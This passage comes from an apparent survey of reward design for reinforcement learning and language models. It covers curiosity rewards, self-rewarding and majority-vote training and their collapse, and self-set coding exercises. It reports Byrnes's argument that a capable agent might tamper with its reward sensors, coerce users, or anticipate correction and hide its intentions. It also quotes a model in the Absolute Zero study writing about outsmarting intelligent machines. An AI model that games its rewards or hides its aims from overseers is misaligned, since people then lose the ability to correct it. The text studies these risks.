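The company prefers careful driving, because fast driving exceeds the limit. If a coin flip decides whether the taxis drive at all, careful driving brings an average of $100,000 and one accident, and fast driving brings $150,000 and 1.5 accidents. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers fast driving. A fixed penalty per accident does not reproduce the company's goal either. Fast driving scores best if the penalty is $90,000, and leaving the taxis parked scores best if it is $110,000.

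Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simpler tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and should choose red in one and blue in the other, in either order. If both orders earn the highest possible reward, red and blue must be equally good in each room, so choosing red in both rooms earns just as much.

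The robot's problem disappears if its state includes the colour it chose last. This limitation matters less for language models, whose state already includes all the text so far. Abel and colleagues also show that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a more serious problem for a general reward, because a designer who doesn't know which environment an agent will work in may be unable to write one reward in advance.

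Bowling and colleagues suggest that the reward hypothesis might make RL necessary for AI, because any system that achieved every goal would at least implicitly maximise reward. This is a weak sense of "necessary", because the theorem describes a system's goals, however it was trained. A system trained only by prediction could also satisfy it.

### Whether almost any reward would do

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment could produce general intelligence. Its example is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and build a company. On this view, the demands of the environment matter more for intelligence than the choice of reward.

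TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that its proponents offer no specific evidence. Silver and colleagues do cite AlphaZero, which developed many Go skills from a reward for winning. They accept that a designer could induce almost any behaviour with a reward made for it, but they make the stronger claim that a wide range of abilities would emerge from a reward that wasn't designed for any of them.

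The pebble example explains why an agent would use those abilities once it had them, but not how it would acquire them. An agent picking up pebbles on a beach earns a steady reward, and its first attempts to build a quarry would earn less. It would have to complete many unrewarded steps before the quarry produced any reward, much like the model facing a 20-step task. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

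Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward can drive intelligence but think the reward should consist of several numbers. They point out that evolution selects for a single measure, reproductive success, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. Separate rewards also make it easier to change goals. A taxi agent that had learned to predict earnings and accidents separately could adapt at once if the company lowered its accident limit, but one trained on a combined score would have to relearn.

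These are good reasons to keep several measurements, but an agent that can take only one action at a time still has to trade them off. Using several rewards delays the decision about how to weigh them and makes it easier to revise. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising a single reward is unacceptably dangerous, because an agent may sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out.

### Rewards that differ from the measure of success

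Even when a designer knows how to measure success, that measure may not be the best reward to train on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe the search for a better one as an optimisation problem. An agent $A$ learns in an environment $E$ using a reward function $r$, which produces a history $h$ of everything it does in its lifetime. A separate fitness function $F$ scores that history. The optimal reward is

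$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F\big(h(A, E, r)\big)\right]$$

the reward that gives the agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might face.

They tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, giving each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

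| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent earned 0.04 more reward per step if it was not thirsty, although thirst did not directly affect its fitness. This small bonus gave it a reason to drink long before it had learned that drinking made eating possible. Rewards that favored relief from thirst too strongly kept agents from eating often enough. The best reward that did not depend on thirst did worse than many that did.

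In a second experiment, the agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each lifetime. The best reward encouraged opening them anyway, so the agents were ready when food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on fitness had to learn about the boxes after the food arrived.

Hunger and curiosity may have evolved for similar reasons. An animal cannot learn which foods to eat from its reproductive success, because that feedback comes far too late. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. They conclude that the motivation to explore evolved, because young animals explore before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

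If this approach is used for AI, someone still has to choose the fitness function. The search also takes a lot of computation. Even in a world of 36 squares, testing each of the 3,240 rewards for one lifetime takes 243 million steps. A comparable search would be impractical for a system whose lifetime included months of real work, so the designers would have to test far fewer rewards or measure fitness over much shorter periods.

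### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers have also designed curiosity rewards by hand. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only for evaluation. One version of their agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games.

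In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to break bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks became harder to predict as the game went on, so curiosity led the agent to break more bricks. The agent also avoided losing, because a new game began with a familiar wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity rewards work well in games because designers build games to keep leading players to something new. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

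An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck on random noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives the example of a television that shows random images. The prediction errors never shrink, so the agent maximises its reward by watching forever. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991 and soon met the problem, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The first solution was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself.

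Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a reward of this kind, called learning progress:

$$r = \log(\text{expected error before the update}) - \log(\text{error after it})$$

Suppose each pixel on the television is randomly 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. Nearby, a lever moves a door in a way the agent has not yet fully learned:

| | Television | Lever and door |
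|---|---|---|
| Error before the update | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Error after the update | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Reward for prediction error, before the update | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reward for learning progress | 0 | 0.69 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would watch the television, while one rewarded for getting better at predicting would pull the lever. Once the second agent could predict the door, pulling the lever would earn it no more reward than watching the television, and it would look for something else to learn.

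Measuring progress is harder in practice because a single observation may be unusually easy or difficult to predict. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the old model's average error in each situation. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their agent explored more of a noisy maze than agents with other curiosity rewards, though they describe exploration amid noise as an open problem.

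Learning progress resembles the RLP reward, which a model receives for thoughts that improve its predictions of text. Both can provide feedback at almost every step without an answer key, but neither measures whether the knowledge is worth having. Because the learning-progress formula uses logarithms, halving a tiny error brings the same reward as halving a large one. An agent could spend years learning the timetables of disused railways and receive a good reward throughout. Curiosity can help an agent learn how the world works, but the agent needs another source of reward to decide what to do with that knowledge.

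### Turning a distant reward into immediate feedback

Temporal-difference learning, which can reinforce a good chess move before the game ends, also works for other long tasks with a clear result. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and receives a reward of 1 if the final tests pass. At the start, its value function predicts a 0.3 chance of success. The agent then reproduces the bug, and the prediction rises to 0.5. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error for that step is

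$$\delta = r + V(\text{new state}) - V(\text{old state}) = 0 + 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$$

Training therefore reinforces the step by 0.2, although the tests have not yet run. It also moves the prediction for the old state towards 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction would rise from 0.3 to 0.32. The rest of the task might go like this:

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward | Temporal-difference error |
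|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Edits the wrong file | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Finds and corrects the fault | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Runs the final tests, which pass | 0.8 | task over | 1 | +0.2 |

Training discourages the mistaken edit even though the attempt succeeded. GRPO would have reinforced every step equally.

The four errors add up to 0.7, the final reward of 1 minus the initial prediction of 0.3. The predictions in between don't affect the total, because each one is added at one step and subtracted at the next. A value function therefore spreads a reward over time without creating any. If a confident comment in the code wrongly raised its prediction, the prediction would fall when the tests failed.

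That correction can't happen until a real result arrives, so on a ten-year project an agent could spend a long time reinforcing steps that only appear to help. Singh and colleagues compare value functions to the way animals learn to seek out signs of food. The signs become rewarding in themselves, but only because food has followed them before.

### Measured signals that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the measurable consequences of a model's actions. In RLHF, a person usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot learn from ideas that the judge wrongly rejects. The reward for a cake recipe could instead come from people who have eaten the cake. Other possible signals include exam results, energy use, profit and the strength of a material.

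No single measurement would suit every user, so they suggest a neural network that combines them. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and it outputs one reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam results. The user's satisfaction then trains the reward network, so the design has two levels:

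$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\Big] \qquad\quad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{satisfaction with } \pi_\phi\big]$$

At the lower level, the agent finds a policy $\pi_\phi$ that maximises the measured reward $r_\phi$. At the upper level, training adjusts the reward network's parameters $\phi$ so that the resulting behaviour satisfies the user. This has the same structure as the optimal reward problem, with user satisfaction in place of fitness.

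Suppose the fitness agent at first gives most weight to steps, and its user complains of exhaustion. The upper level would then give more weight to sleep. If the user gave feedback once a week and a wristband took a reading every minute, the agent would have 10,080 readings for each piece of human feedback. The proposal therefore reduces the need for human feedback but does not eliminate it.

Silver and Sutton also present the upper level as a safety measure. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the upper level could use signs of their concern to change the agent's reward before the agent did serious damage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee alignment with human goals, and that agents pursuing long-term goals autonomously would give people fewer chances to intervene.

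### Whether such an agent would care about people

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like RL agents, argues that this design would produce agents indifferent to people. He expects a sufficiently capable planner to find harmful ways to maximise any reward built from such measurements. The fitness agent could force its user to exercise or tamper with the wristband. Letting the user choose among many combinations of signals does not help if every combination has this problem.

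Byrnes also distinguishes between knowing what people want and wanting it for them. An agent that predicts people well will know when they are distressed, but this knowledge affects its goals only if its reward depends on their distress. Most people have innate social drives that make kindness and approval rewarding. A system trained almost entirely by RL would have no such drives unless its designers built them in. Without them, it might still behave kindly, but only while that was useful.

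Byrnes accepts that users of current systems can notice bad behaviour and correct the reward, and expects this to keep working for some time. But a good enough planner would foresee the correction and try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. The upper level also relies on users' reports, which the agent can influence.

A better reply to Byrnes is that the reward network also receives the user's conversations with the agent, so in principle it could learn to penalise coercion and deception. It need not be a weighted sum of heart rate and sleep. Byrnes acknowledges that he is interpreting a brief description, and he gives examples rather than a proof for his claim that every available reward would be dangerous. But Silver and Sutton do not explain how the network would learn to recognise kinds of harm that no user had yet reported.

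Designers could also limit the agent to short-term rewards, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would remove much of the incentive to plan against people, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes favours working out which rewards in the human brain produce compassion and building something similar. He thinks a solution probably exists, but says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.

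He directs his objection at agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from RL, so it is weaker against systems that begin with pretraining. He attributes much of current language models' apparent kindness to the human text they learned to imitate, which suggests that pretraining may provide some human-like behaviour as well as capability. It is unclear how much of that behaviour would survive if RL came to dominate training, as Silver and Sutton expect.

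## Experiments in which a model scores its own work

The reward network that Silver and Sutton propose would still need people to report whether they were satisfied. Other researchers have tried rewards that come from the language model itself.

### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write answers and grade them. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on 3,200 prompts and answers written by people. To teach it to grade, they added 1,630 model-written evaluations, keeping only those whose scores agreed with people's rankings of the answers. The model then went through a loop:

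1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, awarding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair, unless they tie.
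5. The model trains on these pairs, and the loop begins again with the updated model.

The training step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

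where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the update, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693, and if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, it falls to 0.626. Training only on good answers did not help in their experiments, so the contrast with a worse answer mattered.

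They report results for three rounds, although the first used only the human-derived examples:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-graded pairs added | 0 | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people's rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The model became better at grading as well as answering, even though the later rounds contained no new grading examples. But most of its grading skill came from people. The 1,630 evaluations raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 percentage points, from 65.1%, and the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.0.

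The loop also relied on two other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts in the main experiments. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the self-rewarding model to help the researchers decide when to stop training.

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, which is a weakness because model judges tend to favour long answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in length between the first and third rounds. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same trend. However, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third rounds. The researchers suggest that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

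### Training the judge

If a model's answers improve faster than its grading, it will eventually write answers that it cannot tell apart. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the model evaluate its own grading too. The model grades each answer 11 times. For each prompt, it takes the answer whose grades vary most, compares pairs of its evaluations of that answer, and decides which evaluation in each pair is more accurate. The best and worst evaluations then form a DPO pair. To stop answers from growing longer, the method selects the shorter answer when scores are close.

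Four rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control, but without training the judge, reached 35.5%. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds because it soon developed strong biases. When it compared two evaluations with different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score in 63% of cases before training and 98% after one round. The average grade it gave to the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

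According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, later methods rely less on human input. One trains a judge on model-generated pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately worse, and another method grades individual steps in mathematics. But many of these methods still depend on human prompts, grading formats or initial training examples.

A recent result comes close to the performance of training with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) ran the same GRPO training for 100 steps with different rewards. Calibration means making a judge's confidence match how often it is right. The table shows pass@1 on MATH-500:

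| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge built from the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward produced no significant gain, so further training alone does not explain the improvement from the judges. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary one was too small to rule out chance. Training also lasted only 100 steps, and self-generated rewards can work well at first but fail later.

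### When errors in judgement compound

A self-judge does not have to be perfect, but its errors can damage the model that will judge the next round. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this by training Llama 3.1 8B on a safety task, with GPT-5 as an outside judge. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. The researchers then deliberately reversed some of the correct verdicts and ran three rounds of training:

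| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

The researchers repeated the test with a frozen copy of the original judge. The first update was the same in both versions. After it, the model with 72.1% initial agreement lost another 12.8 points when its judge kept changing, but only 0.1 points when the judge stayed frozen. Most of the damage therefore came from training the judge along with the answers, which happens because both depend on the same parameters.

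This complicates one of the original reasons for self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve with the model because a frozen reward model could limit progress. But a judge that changes during training can also get worse, while a frozen judge's mistakes at least do not grow. The level of agreement at which training began to do harm varied with the model and task, so 80% is not a general threshold.

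The order of the prompts was enough to cause a collapse. When training concentrated on questions where the model disagreed most with the outside judge, the answer quality of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 39.9% after three rounds. CREAM, a later self-rewarding method that uses agreement between rounds to decide how much to trust each preference, was also vulnerable. A developer cannot easily detect the problem from the model's own grades, and would need the outside judge that self-rewarding was meant to replace to measure Zhu and colleagues' agreement score.

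### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Some methods skip written grades and compute the reward from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Intuitor uses a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far those probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary. RENT rewards low entropy. For a response of $T$ tokens, with $\pi_t$ for the predicted distribution at position $t$, the two rewards are

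$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t) \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi_t)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 50%, its self-certainty is 0 and its entropy reward is −0.69. At 90% and 10%, the rewards rise to 0.51 and −0.33. Neither reward depends on whether the more likely token is right.

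*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its whole response. Training on this reward shifts probability towards responses that were already likely, so it can help only if likely responses tend to be good.

Majority voting compares several attempts instead. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample 64 answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct:

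$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then train the model with GRPO on 32 of the attempts. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions in the test, without seeing their answers. The researchers trained a separate copy on each test and measured pass@1:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
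|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Majority-vote training produces large gains in mathematics, even in models that had already been through extensive later training. A version of Llama 8B trained on R1's solutions rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on the AIME. *Learning on the Job* (2025) likewise found that adding majority-vote training after another form of RL gave Qwen3-8B its best mathematics scores. But the majority vote is a poor training target when most of a model's answers are wrong, and Mistral-Nemo, which started at 0.8% on the AIME, fell to zero.

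Even a wrong vote can give partly correct feedback. Suppose a model makes ten wrong attempts at a problem, four with the same answer and six with different ones. Majority voting wrongly rewards the four, but it correctly gives the other six a reward of 0. If the correct answer is in the minority, however, it gets the same reward as nonsense. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information about less common answers.

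### Why internal rewards sharpen a model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model keeps training on its own majority vote. Let $p$ be the model's current probability of giving the most common answer. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the current model, the best policy for that round's votes gives this answer a probability of

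$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the update multiplies the weight of the most common answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A correct answer that starts at 60% rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

A correct answer that starts at 40%, against a wrong one at 60%, suffers the reverse:

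| Full updates | Correct answer in the majority | Correct answer in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Each update in this table takes the model all the way to the best policy for the current votes. A single gradient step goes only part of the way, and most of the researchers' runs had no drift penalty, so the table shows the direction of training but not its real speed.

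Under the theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every step makes real progress. The relative probabilities of the responses that reach that answer stay the same. This is sharpening in a strict sense, because training removes every other answer and adds nothing new. The proof by He and colleagues covers only majority voting. They sketch a similar argument for several confidence rewards, but self-certainty needs a separate one.

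To test the theorem, they trained a model on single problems and sampled 1,024 attempts at each step. On one problem, the most common answer rose from 12.7% of attempts at the first step to 39.4% by step 10 and 99.8% by step 50. In another experiment, they rewarded low entropy on 25 separate problems. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct on only three of them. Two answers became correct and one became incorrect.

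The theorem treats each problem in isolation, but in practice training on one problem also changes a model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where its most confident attempt was usually wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. This effect may explain how Zuo and colleagues' models outperformed the starting model's majority vote, which would otherwise seem to be the limit. Internal rewards can therefore improve a model's overall accuracy, but only if its confidence is a good guide to correctness on enough problems.

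### Early gains and later collapse

Most internal rewards work for a while and then fail. The researchers He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, comparing rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on the real answers. Majority voting initially did as well or better on three competition tests. As training with it continued, the model's attempts increasingly agreed with each other, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

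The way a model failed depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, but a 100-token response has only 0.003%.
- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Self-certainty was the most stable across different settings, but it also brought little improvement.

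The model collapsed within about 220 steps when it made 16 or 32 attempts per problem, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer, even though more attempts make the vote more reliable. Larger models also tended to collapse sooner than smaller ones from the same family, and He and colleagues suggest that their greater capacity makes them more sensitive to mistaken rewards.

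Earlier training considerably affected how stable the models were. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a version with supervised fine-tuning improved before it failed. A small Qwen model trained on R1's solutions remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary RL with known answers. The researchers therefore propose using a short majority-vote run to test whether a base model is worth training with RL. The test needs no answer key and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full RL training on all seven models.

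Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The model trained on 32 problems also drifted less than half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition tests improved.

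Training on the 40 problems of a single competition was also stable, so majority voting is useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions. The AIME's 30 problems are well within the safe range, which may be why Zuo and colleagues saw such good results there. But adding more problems brings the collapse back, so this use is hard to scale up.

Researchers are trying to detect or delay the failure. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each leading answer is and how often it changes, so that training can be adjusted before a correct minority answer disappears. *Co-RL* (2026) trains a diverse group of models together because a single model's rewards can reinforce its own biases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the votes, which adds an external reward.

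### When checking adds something

Self-judgement can improve a model only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. They define it as

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers after filtering}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

where $J$ is average accuracy and the filter keeps the answers that the model itself rates highly.

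Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. When it checks them, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If it accepted 60% of both kinds, it would keep 24 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 40%, and training on the accepted answers would teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

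Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models available in 2024. The results for the Qwen2 models show how much it depends on the task:

| Model size | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

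For factual questions, checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. A model that cannot name a country's capital has little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong city. Sudoku is different because looking for repeated numbers in a completed grid is much easier than filling it in. Even with four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models could use this advantage, so a task that is easy to check helps only if the model can carry out the check.

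In mathematics, the smallest models usually had no positive gap. With the more stable ways of checking answers, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Self-rewarding thus depends on pretraining much as other RL on language models does. Pretraining has to give the model some ability to judge answers as well as produce them.

The gap also shrinks as a model trains on its own scores. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. This happened both when they trained the models on the accepted answers and when they used RL.

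The example of 100 answers suggests why. A model that always makes the same mistakes when checking will accept the same 24 wrong answers next time. Once training has removed the answers it rejects, it accepts everything it writes, and accuracy stays at 57%. Song and colleagues found signs of this convergence. Repeated rounds raised pass@k at small $k$ but lowered it at large $k$, possibly because the models could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

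He and colleagues tested self-checking over a longer run with Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution requires only simple arithmetic. The model judged whether its own expressions reached the target, and training used those verdicts as rewards. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found expressions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues classify this reward as external because the task is easy to check, but the verdict still came from the model. The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to more than 80%.

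## Experiments in which something outside the model checks the work

The model made mistakes when checking its own Countdown solutions, though a few lines of code could have checked the arithmetic without error. He et al. found that the model's verdicts still worked much better as a reward than low entropy did, and that the accuracy of those verdicts eventually settled above 50%. People supplied the 4,000 training puzzles, the checking prompts and an exact scoring program to measure how often the verdicts were right.

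Other systems check the model's work using a program, a proof checker or a document. The model attempts the problems and sometimes writes them too, but it can't earn more reward just by agreeing with itself.

### Coding exercises checked by Python

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set and solve coding exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part hidden. Suppose the program adds up a list of numbers:

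- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input [2, 5] and predicts the output, 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7 and looks for an input. Python runs the program on the model's guess, so any list that adds up to 7 counts.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some inputs with their outputs, and writes the program. Python tests the result on further examples that the model has not seen.

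Python accepts an exercise only if the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so the model can set exercises that it usually fails and the answer key will still be right.

If the model solves an exercise in a share $s$ of its attempts, it earns a reward for having proposed it:

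$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model attempts each exercise eight times, an exercise it solves once earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times earns 0.5. An exercise it always or never solves earns nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems. The scores are averages in per cent:

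| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the practice tasks were all in code. They were larger in the bigger Qwen models and small in Llama, which started out much weaker.

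The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people, but that competitor had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for the competitor, which trained on 57,000 selected problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers made using conventional later training, scored 46.7%. Self-set exercises therefore replaced a great deal of human-written training material, but they did not take the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B beyond what such material could achieve.

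Learning which exercises to set contributed little to the gain. When the researchers trained the model only to solve exercises, without rewarding it for proposing good ones, it scored 45.4% overall and kept about four fifths of the gain.

The system used Python to check the answers but not the reasoning behind them. During one exercise, the Llama version wrote, "The aim is to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

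### What happens when a vote supplies the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a similar loop for mathematics questions without a program to answer them. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions. Another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label for training. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with that label, the Challenger earns

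$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is highest when only half of the answers agree. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions on which the majority vote is a poor guide to the truth. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because a harder program still has an answer that Python can compute.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels on 200 questions from each round. It judged 79% of them correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini produced lower figures. It also covered a version in which one model played both roles:

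| Round | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
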